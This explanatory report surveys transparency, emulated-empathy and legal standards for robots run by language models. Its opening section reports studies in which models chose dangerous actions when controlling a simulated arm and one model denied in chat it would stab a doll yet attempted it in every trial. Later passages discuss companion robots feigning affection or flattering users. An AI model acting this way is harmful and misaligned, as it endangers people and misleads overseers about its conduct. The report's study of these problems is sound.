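A larger study, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), reached a partly different result. It gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one task, the only free place to put a knife was a child's toy box. The study ran 11,480 episodes, including controls without the hazard. In the hazardous episodes, the models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time when asked in chat what a robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from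 the three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and the two GPT models never went above 10%.

The two studies therefore disagree about closed models, even though both include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The degree of control can't fully explain this, because Sun and colleagues saw refusals collapse even when the models only called ready-made skills. The studies also used different tasks and prompts, and both sets of tasks are small. Alt's scene descriptions always gave the model the evidence of danger. A robot maker would still need to test its own machine before relying on either result.

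These experiments bear directly on IEEE 7001's level 4 for users, the "what would you do if…?" function. Asking a model in text what it would do as a robot is very close to using that function. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in text that it would not stab a baby doll, but attempted to do so in every simulated trial in which it had the same list of objects. A father who asked such a robot about a dangerous situation would get a reassuring but wrong answer. An assessor could catch this by putting the robot in the situation and comparing what it does with what it said it would do.

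Alt found that the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes, so logs would often show that the danger was visible beforehand. When the models controlled a robot step by step, the figure was only 55%, and in 32% of those episodes they didn't mention the hazard at all. This may be partly because the log held less of their reasoning.

### What researchers should report

Matuszek and colleagues wrote their guidelines for researchers who study robots and human users. The guidelines grew out of a 2024 workshop with more than 30 participants and are recommendations published in a journal, not backed by a standards body. The authors start by comparing the use of language models with "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot. Researchers are expected to disclose the wizard, and the authors ask them to disclose a language model for the same reason.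 They call a model that merely fills a gap in a robot's software a "Scarecrow", after the character without a brain.

Like IEEE 7001, the guidelines distinguish five groups, but the groups are different.

| Group | What it should learn | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Architecture, model, data, prompts, ethical risks | Research papers |
| Engineers | What the model depends on, its inputs and outputs, known failures | Technical reports and short model summaries |
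| End users | How the model affects the robot, and the risks | Quick-start guides, tutorials, the robot itself |
| Decision makers, such as hospital managers and parents | Effects on behaviour, and the risks, before they buy | Public specification sheets, training |
| Lawyers and regulators | Ethical risks and legal questions | Policy briefs, public documents |

Adding decision makers is useful because the nurse who works beside a robot seldom chose it. Matuszek and colleagues deliberately leave out bystanders, though they grant that bystanders may have privacy concerns, whereas IEEE 7001 gives bystanders their own levels. Matuszek and colleagues also have no separate group for accident investigators.

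At a minimum, a paper should state which model and version the researchers used, why they chose it, how they evaluated it, whether it is a stopgap or part of a product they recommend, what role it plays in the robot, and what ethical implications follow. The fuller advice adds the exact prompts, the history of earlier prompts, the dates of use and any seed (a number that makes random choices easier to repeat). These details belong in the minimum list too, because they matter so much for repeating a study.

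The guidelines include a sample report for an imaginary robot that helps people assemble a toy. The report names the version of GPT-4o, gives the dates of use and reproduces the prompt. It states that the camera shows only the participants' hands and arms, but that skin tone might still affect the model. It also estimates the study's electricity use at 15.3 kilowatt-hours, based on 20 participants giving 16.3 instructions each at 0.047 kilowatt-hours per instruction. Elsewhere, the guidelines estimate that a query to the older GPT-4 uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours, more than six times as much. Even conscientious estimates can be far off when researchers can't see inside a supplier's data centre.

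The minimum list has no question about whether the robot's explanations are faithful. A team could answer all six questions fully and still demonstrate a robot that gives invented reasons. However, the guidelines recommend telling users that a language model produces some of the interaction and may be wrong, with examples of how it fails. They also warn against "transparency-washing", in which a company publishes information mainly to escape blame for what users fail to understand.

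### Do these robots need their own requirements?

The case for leaving the standards alone is that they already apply. IEEE 7001 covers systems that learn and rules out made-up reasons. A standard also stays useful longer if it doesn't name a technology. Requirements written for the chatbots of 2023 might have specified word filters and left out robot arms. Winfield and colleagues also note that a committee can update IEEE 7001 as AI advances, without starting again.

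People who want new requirements can accept all this and still object that the definitions require more than the tests check. For a conventional robot, checking only that a "why" function exists was a reasonable shortcut, because building one meant connecting it to the program's real decisions. With a language model, anyone can build the function without that connection. The draft's levels for investigators also don't mention prompts or model versions, although someone investigating such a robot can do little without them. Azeem and colleagues go further and would keep a general-purpose robot off the market after a single dangerous failure. Their caution is understandable, but no finite number of tests can show that a system with random output never fails.

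The objection about testing seems right, and it calls for a supplement to IEEE 7001 more than a separate standard. The supplement could require makers to name the model version, log its full input and output, repeat the assessment when the model changes, and check a sample of the robot's explanations and predictions against what it does. Specifying a particular benchmark or pass mark would be premature while two studies from the same autumn disagree about the same models. Makers could choose test situations suited to their robot and publish the results with the number of trials. For example, RoboTED's maker might ask the bear what it would do at the top of the stairs, then put it there a few hundred times and compare its behavior with its answer.

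## What do standards ask of robots that act as if they care?

A companion robot that runs on a language model may say "I like you" without anyone having planned it. It can also suggest affection by leaning closer or nuzzling a hand. IEEE's two documents on emulated empathy cover both these displays and the detection of people's feelings. IEEE 7014 applies to all kinds of autonomous systems, and IEEE 7014.1 applies to general-purpose AI sold as a companion, partner or assistant. Neither bans machines that act as if they care, so most of the argument is about how much of this behavior to allow.

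### Weak and strong empathy

*Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024), a white paper written while 7014.1 was in preparation, divides empathy into two kinds. Weak empathy is sensing, reading or profiling people's states and behaviour and interacting with them accordingly, as when a care robot detects a shaky voice and speaks more slowly. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling, solidarity, being present with the other person and responsibility towards them, as when a neighbour hears the same voice and stays the night.

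On this account, machines have only weak empathy, and the problem arises when a company uses it to imitate strong empathy. Bakir and McStay define emulated empathy as displaying the appearance of strong empathy, but elsewhere they treat it as another name for weak empathy. The difference matters for a robot that slows its speech for an upset person but never claims to be sorry for her, because it has weak empathy without imitating the strong kind.

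A machine can also seem empathic when nobody designed it to. A language model may respond gently to a sad message without labelling it "sad". *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition poorly handles the questions raised by systems that avoid such labels, and proposes that ethical standards fill the gap.

### What IEEE 7014 asks of developers

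The IEEE P7014 Working Group's *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014) covers systems that identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. These include a classroom camera used to detect boredom and a robot with eyes that look sad. IEEE published the standard in June 2024, and it is free to read for personal use.

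The group that wrote the standard could not agree on one ethical theory and decided not to impose one. Instead, the group's chair says in *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, the standard requires developers and anyone else with some control over a system to be open about its purpose, its likely capabilities, and why they chose a particular technology. They also have to explain their ethical choices, such as why they think the system suits its users and whether they should restrict who gets it. These duties last from the first design until the system is retired.

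Before publication, Bland also wrote in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that makers must explain how and why a system selects emotional data, models a person's state and acts on the result. For example, a care robot might infer sadness from a downturned mouth. A stroke can leave one side of a man's mouth drooping permanently, so the robot might misread him as sad and try to cheer him up for years. A maker that had to justify its model for stroke patients would probably discover this error before selling them the robot.

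Bland hopes that outsiders can later compare a company's claims with what happened, and judge whether it should have seen the harm coming. But 7014, like IEEE 7000, can't stop a company from making a bad choice and explaining it well. The group's members worried early on, in Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), that guidance too open to interpretation might serve as "ethical whitewashing". They said they were therefore combining normative guidance with tools for self-assessment. But self-assessment is a weak check on a company that profits from the feature it is assessing.

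### The 29 recommendations of IEEE 7014.1

IEEE published the 55-page *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), or 7014.1, on 12 June 2026, four months after its standards board approved it. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* says the working group had around 70 people from many countries. The lab's director, Andrew McStay of Bangor University, chaired the group, so most public accounts of the document come from people who helped write it.

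The table gives the main advice on five subjects. It draws on the lab's summary, McStay's *Intimate Functionality* (2026), and the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public* (2026). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Subject | What 7014.1 recommends | What it could mean for a robot at home |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Be open about being a machine; explain weak empathy at the start and again in long sessions; mark simulated support as simulated | After an hour's talk, the robot repeats that it can detect sadness in a voice but doesn't feel any |
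| Dependency | Detect early signs; design for wellbeing instead of time spent | The robot notices that its owner talks to it all day and suggests ringing a friend |
| Flattery | Don't use sycophancy to keep people engaged | It doesn't agree that a daughter is selfish because she visits only on Sundays |
| Children | Allow for what users of different ages understand; exclude sexual and graphically violent content as appropriate | A bear for five-year-olds has a narrower range of topics than one for teenagers |
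| Crises | Steer distressed users towards human help; don't treat AI as the answer to mental illness | It offers to call a relative or a helpline |

The advice on deception is the easiest to check, because an assessor can sit through a long session and wait for the reminder. Dependency is much harder to check. A robot can count hours of conversation, but six hours a day may be a warning sign in a teenager and a comfort to a bedridden man with no visitors. To distinguish the two cases, the robot would have to collect information about who else its owner sees, which is the kind of intimate information that companies should also protect under 7014.1.

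Flattery is similarly hard to identify from a robot's words alone. If a robot tells a nervous patient that she is doing well, the remark may be kind and true, or it may be a trick to keep her talking. An assessor would have to test the robot with people who are plainly wrong and see whether it ever disagrees with them.

For children, the group is concerned about design as well as content, because human-like and animal-like designs can confuse a child about what a machine is. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, treats this likeness as something designers can reduce to lower risk. That seems more promising than filtering what a very lifelike machine says.

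The document also covers "ghostbots", digital recreations of dead people. A care robot that spoke in the voice of a widow's late husband would presumably count as one. Alexander Laffer, who contributed to 7014.1, wants a waiting period after a death before anyone can create a ghostbot of the person.

### Does this cover robots?

IEEE 7014 clearly covers robots that act as if they care, since its scope doesn't depend on whether a system has a body. IEEE 7014.1 is narrower and applies to general-purpose AI products "marketed as" empathic partners, companions, assistants and the like. Emotional AI Lab's *Companions* lists robots and physical AI among what the working group meant to address. RoboTED rebuilt on a language model would therefore fall under 7014.1 if its maker marketed it as a companion. Paro, a therapeutic robot used in care for the elderly, would fall under 7014 only, unless somebody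 put a general-purpose model inside it.

Marketing is an odd basis for deciding which robots a standard covers. A hospital delivery robot that chats with patients could win their affection even if it is marketed only for deliveries. A Virginia state report, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), found no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the technology and its design. The same reasoning should apply to robots.

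Some of the remedies, such as putting a small label next to a sympathetic message, also suit apps better than robots. A robot that strokes someone's arm can't label the gesture, and announcing "this is simulated" each time would be absurd.

Two IEEE drafts deal with robots more directly: P7017 on human–robot interaction and P7027 on trust in robots at home and around children. Another project, P2089.4, belongs to IEEE's series on digital services for children. Until IEEE finishes these, the maker of a companion robot has to adapt advice written mainly for conversation.

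### Does a show of feeling always deceive?

Bakir and McStay set out the case against emulated empathy before giving their own view. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, argued in 2002 that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves and fail in a duty to see the world as it is. Noel and Amanda Sharkey hold that a person is deceived if a robot's looks and behaviour lead her to believe it cares for her, even if nobody intended the deception. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, objects that a robot that expresses concern tricks its user into thinking the relationship is mutual.

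Aimee van Wynsberghe adds the worry that people who get used to companions that need nothing in return may lose the habit of caring for one another. Researchers could test this prediction. They could not test Sparrow's argument in the same way, because it would hold even if robots made everyone who had one happier and kinder.

Bakir and McStay reply that people accept plenty of deception, such as white lies, placebos and stage plays. Many thank Apple's assistant Siri while knowing that it has no feelings. Bakir and McStay think deception by an empathic machine can be acceptable when it makes the interaction work better in the user's interest, or when it entertains an audience that knows what is going on, as a puppet show does.

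A machine may use weak empathy, but it should not do so to hide other abilities or motives, or go to lengths to suggest that its affection is mutual. It should give accurate information about itself and not "feign mental states". The test is whether the deception has real-world consequences and whether people could be at all confused about what the machine is. Expectations are higher for machines that take on socially important roles, where people count on loyalty. These are the authors' views, and neither IEEE nor the working group has adopted them as a position.

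A robot that says "I missed you" is deceptive on both accounts, because it claims a mental state it doesn't have. The accounts differ on behaviour that makes no claim in words, such as a sad tone of voice when delivering bad news. The Sharkeys ask what the listener ends up believing. Bakir and McStay start from a definition in which the deceiver misleads others into believing something it doesn't believe itself. That definition fits a company better than a robot, which may have no beliefs. The Sharkeys' version is more useful for a standard, since an assessor can ask users what they believe but can seldom find out what a design team intended.

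Culture may also affect where people draw the line between subjects and objects. Bakir and McStay suggest that someone from a Shinto background may be more open to seeing an object as a subject. IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* reports that the organisers of two workshops in Tokyo in June 2024 nevertheless recommended separating strong from weak empathy.

### A care robot for someone with dementia

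Dementia is a hard case for both views, because a puppet show is harmless only when the audience knowingly consents to it, and a person with dementia may not be able to. Suppose a woman called Edith lives in a care home with a talking robot. Staff explain to her on Monday what it is, but by Tuesday she thinks it is her sister. The table applies both views to four things the robot might do.

| Behaviour | Any show of feeling deceives | Acceptable under conditions |
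|---|---|---|
| Speaks softly when she sounds upset | Wrong if it leads her to believe that the robot cares | Acceptable, since it serves her and claims nothing |
| Says "I missed you" when she wakes | Wrong | Wrong, since it feigns a mental state |
| Looks sad until she takes her tablets | Wrong | Unclear; it may help her, but she is confused and the consequences are real |
| Turns its head away while its cameras keep recording | Wrong | Wrong unless the concealment serves some greater good |

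The tablets are the most difficult case. Bakir and McStay cite researchers who think a robot may need to deceive Alzheimer's patients to get them to cooperate with treatment, and they list this among the possible justifications. Yet Edith's case fails their test on both counts, because she is confused about what the robot is and swallows a drug as a result. The sad face works on her because she thinks someone will be hurt if she refuses. The family could at least question a nurse who used the same trick.

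The strict view gives a clear answer here but a harsh one elsewhere. It seems to rule out the soft voice too if Edith takes it as a sign of love, which she may well do whatever the designers intended. A robot that spoke to her flatly to avoid any misunderstanding would be more honest but less pleasant company, and it probably wouldn't stop her from believing it loved her.

When Edith asks whether the robot is her sister, the white paper's recommendation is that it should reveal its identity, and IEEE 7001's rule that a system identify itself supports this. But if her sister is dead, a blunt correction could make her grieve again every afternoon. The robot could answer, "I'm the robot that helps with lunch. What was your sister like?" This answer is true and lets her talk about someone she loves.

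The conditional view works better in Edith's case, provided that someone other than the robot's maker applies the conditions. The robot can keep the gentle behaviour that comforts her, but it should not claim to have feelings or show emotion to make her comply. Her relatives can agree to the robot on her behalf, but their agreement doesn't make her any less confused, so it can't justify the pretence the way an audience's knowledge does in the theatre.

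### Does it help to tell people?

Much of 7014.1's advice on deception relies on disclosure, and experiments show that disclosure changes how people respond. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference was largest for replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which is roughly what Bakir and McStay call strong empathy.

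In an older field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers saw the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it was the same program.

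It is less clear that disclosure prevents attachment. Both experiments dealt with brief contact, and neither involved a robot. McStay and Bakir's 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions suggests that people can feel close to an AI even when they know it can't feel. Some 77% knew this, but just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. A survey can't show what they would have done without that knowledge, but it is hard to argue that these teenagers confide in chatbots only because nobody has told them that AI can't feel.

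Laffer makes a similar point about labels. "Just saying 'this is AI' is often not enough," he told the University of Winchester, and he wants the design itself to remind people that the companion is synthetic. Some evidence suggests that design matters. Bakir and McStay cite a study of American adults by Cohn and colleagues, in which human-like cues in a voice conversation led people to believe that a language model's information was more accurate and less risky. A plainer voice might therefore work better than a warm voice that announces it is AI. Edith also wouldn't have to remember an announcement.

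### Products that earn more when people stay

The fall in sales also shows why a company might prefer to keep quiet. IEEE 7014.1 is voluntary, and several of its recommendations cost money. A company that follows the advice on dependency has to find its most devoted customers and encourage them to use the product less.

Incentives can cause harm that nobody intends. Bland, who calls himself a bit of a techno-utopian, fears that a system rewarded for sales would come to make its pitch when a person is tired or lonely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise lists misaligned optimisation objectives among the causes of harm, but as a hypothesis to test. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), from the American campaign group Public Citizen, more bluntly describes the big technology companies as "desperate for returns" on their AI investments.

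Supporters of 7014.1 reasonably answer that ignoring it may become expensive. Several families have sued the makers of chatbots, and the Emotional AI Lab offers the document to courts as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. A company would find it harder to plead ignorance of emotional dependency when a free document had recommended checking for the signs. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they are a weaker threat in countries where people seldom sue.

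McStay writes that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth" by citing it in codes of practice, purchasing rules or guidance on compliance. Legislators have already acted on parts of the problem. For example, the EU has a disclosure duty, China sets limits on emotional dependence, and New York requires companion products to remind users repeatedly that the program can't feel human emotion.

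Robot makers have somewhat different incentives. A maker that sells a robot outright earns nothing from extra hours of conversation, and if it rents a language model by the word, a talkative owner costs it money. If it charges a monthly subscription, it would want the owner attached enough to renew. When a care home buys the robot, it can write 7014.1's recommendations into the contract, which gives a voluntary document more force than it has over a free app. But the home's interests aren't quite the same as the residents'. A manager who is short of staff may be glad of a robot that keeps a resident occupied all afternoon.

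## Which of these standards carry legal force?

BS 8611 and the IEEE 7000 series are not legally binding by themselves. EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, comes closer. Since October 2026, EU law has presumed that a company following it meets one part of the AI Act, although that part won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. China's industry ministry wants a compulsory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, but so far it has only proposed writing one.

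### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The simplest way to give a standard legal force is to write it into a contract. If a hospital orders a cleaning robot that must reach level 3 of IEEE 7001 for investigators, a supplier whose robot doesn't log its decisions has broken the contract. The hospital can then reject the robot or claim damages. The clause has to require something specific enough to breach, such as handing over a completed BS 8611 risk assessment. A contract mainly protects the people who signed it, so a patient who trips over the robot usually can't enforce the clause.

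Public purchasing works in the same way on a larger scale. A health service that buys hundreds of robots can make a standard worth following for every manufacturer that wants its business. IEEE published a standard on buying AI systems, IEEE 3119, in 2025. In the EU, however, procurement law requires public buyers who name a standard to add the words "or equivalent", so a manufacturer can still bid if it proves that its robot meets the same need in another way.

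A standard can also count in court as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even against a manufacturer that never agreed to follow it. For example, the family of a widow who became dependent on a companion robot could cite IEEE 7014.1. A judge wouldn't have to treat the standard as decisive, and the manufacturer couldn't win just by showing that its rivals ignored it too. In the American *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owner liable, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

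Legislators can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it in a law, as the US Congress did in 2008 with ASTM F963, an industry standard on toy safety. The EU generally prefers a weaker form of citation, which lets companies meet the law either by following the standard or in another way. A government can also adopt a standard that is compulsory from the start. China has compulsory national standards, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails to meet one.

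### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act imposes its main product requirements on high-risk systems, which can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It states these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the details. For example, the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, but it doesn't specify how quickly a robot should stop when someone presses a button.

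The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which sent its first one on AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Both accepted it. According to the Commission, the request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Most of these match a requirement that the Act places on high-risk systems or their providers.

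CEN and CENELEC then write and publish the standards. Critics have complained about both the speed and the openness of this process. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. An annex to each standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

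From then on, the law presumes that a company that meets the standard meets those requirements. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an inspector doubts that a care robot's manufacturer controls changes to its software properly. A manufacturer that invented its own procedures has to persuade the inspector that they satisfy the Act, but if it followed the harmonised standard, the inspector can overturn the presumption only by showing that something is wrong.

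The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements listed in the standard's annex. BSI, which publishes the British edition of EN 18286, advertises the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That claim is too broad, because the standard deals with quality management, and a manufacturer with excellent quality management could still sell a robot that records nothing.

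The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" as a fallback if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline. These give the same presumption as harmonised standards. The Commission calls the presumption unique to harmonised standards, which is true in comparison with its voluntary codes of practice but not with common specifications.

### EN 18286 and the standards still to come

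CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and came more than three years after the original request.

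A quality management system is the set of written procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard contains requirements and guidance, and isn't specific to any sector. A company that makes software for sorting job applications would therefore use the same text as one that makes surgical robots.

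The standard concerns accountability more than transparency. The Act requires a provider's quality management system to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, so an authority should be able to find out who approved a change to a robot's software, but that wouldn't explain why the robot acted as it did.

For that, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, matters more. CEN doesn't expect to publish it until 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, prEN 18229-1 would give a presumption of conformity from about the start of September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk deadline. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but they can't rely on it legally, and its text may change.

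### The high-risk deadlines moved

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force six days earlier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all behind schedule, and that keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive.

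The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. The original date for those products was 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

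Some robots will be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment's preamble applies this rule to the whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without extra certification. The rule is meant to spare companies from redesigning products halfway through their commercial life, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to launch a model just before the deadline, even if they sell only a few units at first.

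A robot that runs on a language model may lose this protection sooner than a conventional one, because its design is less likely to stay the same. If the supplier replaces the model and the robot begins to make different decisions, the design has arguably changed significantly. A small update that only corrects the robot's pronunciation probably doesn't count. Many updates will fall in between, and manufacturers and authorities are likely to disagree about them. When public authorities are the intended users of a high-risk system, its provider and the authority using it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

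### The disclosure duties already apply

The amendment did not change the main disclosure duties in Article 50. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, and a care home that uses a robot to infer emotions from faces or voices must tell the people affected. Both disclosures are due by the time a person first interacts with the system or is exposed to it. The provider of a lifelike android that identifies itself as AI only when it is switched on each morning would therefore probably be in breach.

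Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty was written with fake recordings in mind, but a robot's artificial voice is also synthetic audio, so robot makers need to check whether an exception covers them.

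A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to companies that have just outgrown that category.

No harmonised standard covers these duties. The standards in preparation concern high-risk systems, and the one on transparency deals with the information that users of such systems need. For Article 50, the Commission has relied on guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. According to the preamble to the amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and don't grant a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer therefore can't obtain that presumption for the disclosure rule most likely to affect a talking robot today. Following IEEE 7001's rule that a system should identify itself at the start of every interaction is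 a sensible way to comply, but an authority would still have to judge compliance for itself.

### Is a robot a machine or an AI system?

Most robots legally count as machinery, so they come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. Under the original AI Act, a manufacturer of machinery with high-risk AI would have had to meet both laws. A 2026 amendment moved machinery to a list of sectors, including cars and aviation, where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to high-risk AI systems.

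The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act and receive the presumption of conformity under machinery law. EN 18286 and the planned logging standard may therefore still be useful to robot makers.

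AI in a product with its own safety law counts as high-risk only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The amendment defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The preamble excludes functions that serve only convenience or user assistance.

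These conditions produce an odd result for language-model robots. Suppose a model directs a robot's arm while an ordinary program limits the arm's speed and force. The model may well be a safety component, because its mistakes could hurt someone. But for AI, machinery law requires an outside assessment only when a system with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, and here the ordinary program does that. The model would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category, although it is the part of the robot that engineers understand least. The rule has some justification, since a reliable limit on force protects people from many of the model's errors, but that limit doesn't help much if the robot hands someone the wrong medicine.

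The table applies the rules to some invented robots. It draws on the amendment and on the examples in European Commission's *AI Act* page.

| Robot | What its AI does | Likely position under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Learns to detect people and stops the arm when they come close | High-risk; requirements come through the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Keeps instruments away from blood vessels | High-risk; the AI Act applies directly from 2 August 2028 |
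| Companion robot in a care home | Infers sadness from residents' faces | High-risk from 2 December 2027; the home must already inform residents |
| Classroom robot | Infers unhappiness from pupils' faces | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Hospital reception robot | Decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first | High-risk from 2 December 2027; disclosure duty already applies |
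| Talking teddy bear | Holds conversations only | Toy safety law applies; disclosure duty already applies unless the bear is obviously a machine |

The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces as well as schools, and a care home is a workplace for its staff. The companion robot's manufacturer would probably have to stop it from reading the nurses' faces while it reads the residents'. If the robot judged mood only from the words people used, it would fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which requires biometric data such as a face or voice.

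The amendment may also have left a gap in the disclosure rules. It keeps only a few articles of the AI Act in force for high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 is neither among them nor among the rules that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. Read literally, the Act does not require a humanoid robot to reveal that it is a machine if a single AI system both handles its speech and keeps its arms away from people. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 use humanoid robots as an example. Manufacturers who rely on the gap can also expect trouble, because many robots use separate systems for speech and safety, and the speech system would remain under Article 50.

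### Why IEEE and BSI documents give no presumption

The presumption of conformity depends on who wrote a standard and at whose request. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, can produce harmonised standards, and only if the Commission asks for them. IEEE cannot produce them. BSI belongs to CEN and CENELEC, but it wrote BS 8611 as a purely British document. BS EN 18286 is the British edition of a European standard, so its presumption in the EU comes from that standard, not from BSI's authority.

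CEN can adopt ISO standards as European standards under an agreement between the two bodies. IEEE 7000 could in principle take this route, since ISO and IEC have already adopted it, but it would still need to fit the Act's requirements closely enough for the Commission to cite it. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit them closely enough, even though it was written specifically for managing AI.

Even without these formal obstacles, the content of the ethics standards would cause difficulties. A presumption of legal compliance makes sense only when meeting the standard makes it likely that the company meets the law. BS 8611 has no requirements to meet, and the threshold for complying with IEEE 7001 is so low that an inspector couldn't infer from compliance that a robot keeps a log or that a person can stop it.

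Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a robot maker may still support its case by including a BS 8611 risk assessment or an IEEE 7001 assessment in the file it shows to an authority. The authority would have to check whether the document covers everything the law requires, and the manufacturer would have to fill any gaps. That extra work may be reason enough for a small company to buy the harmonised European standard instead.

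### China's guidelines for robot researchers

China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. The guidelines, written by the AI ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee, have no binding force of their own. The People's Daily report *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers.

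The guidelines contain five principles: putting people first, safety under human oversight, privacy with minimal data collection, fairness and inclusion, and traceable responsibility. These resemble the principles of the OECD and other bodies, but the requirements that follow are more specific than usual. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry a prominent, easily recognised mark identifying them as robots. They should not hide that they are not human or imitate people in confusing ways. People should also be able to take control of a robot and pause, adjust or end what it is doing.

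The strictest provisions cover children, older people and people with disabilities, and robots that interact emotionally with anyone. Developers should assess whether users might become attached, grow dependent on the relationship or find it hard to leave, and should provide a way to end both the interaction and the relationship. According to 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, developers must not make longer use or stronger attachment an optimisation goal. IEEE 7014.1 similarly advises designing for wellbeing instead of time spent. An outsider could check whether a company optimises for use or attachment by looking at what it rewards its model for during training, if the company shows its records.

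For highly autonomous robots, the guidelines call for a dedicated oversight mechanism, clear limits on what the robot may decide on its own, and points at which a person must confirm a decision. 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, adds that developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. An ethics committee should then review the project again if necessary. This would cover a robot whose supplier changes its language model after testing.

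Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, defended stricter rules for robots by arguing that software can sometimes undo an error, whereas a robot's mistake may be an irreversible physical act. Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, described oversight as the practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. That is difficult with a robot driven by a language model, since the person with the stop button may have only a second or two to act and no idea why the robot is moving. The guidelines appear to let developers decide how quickly a person must be able to step in.

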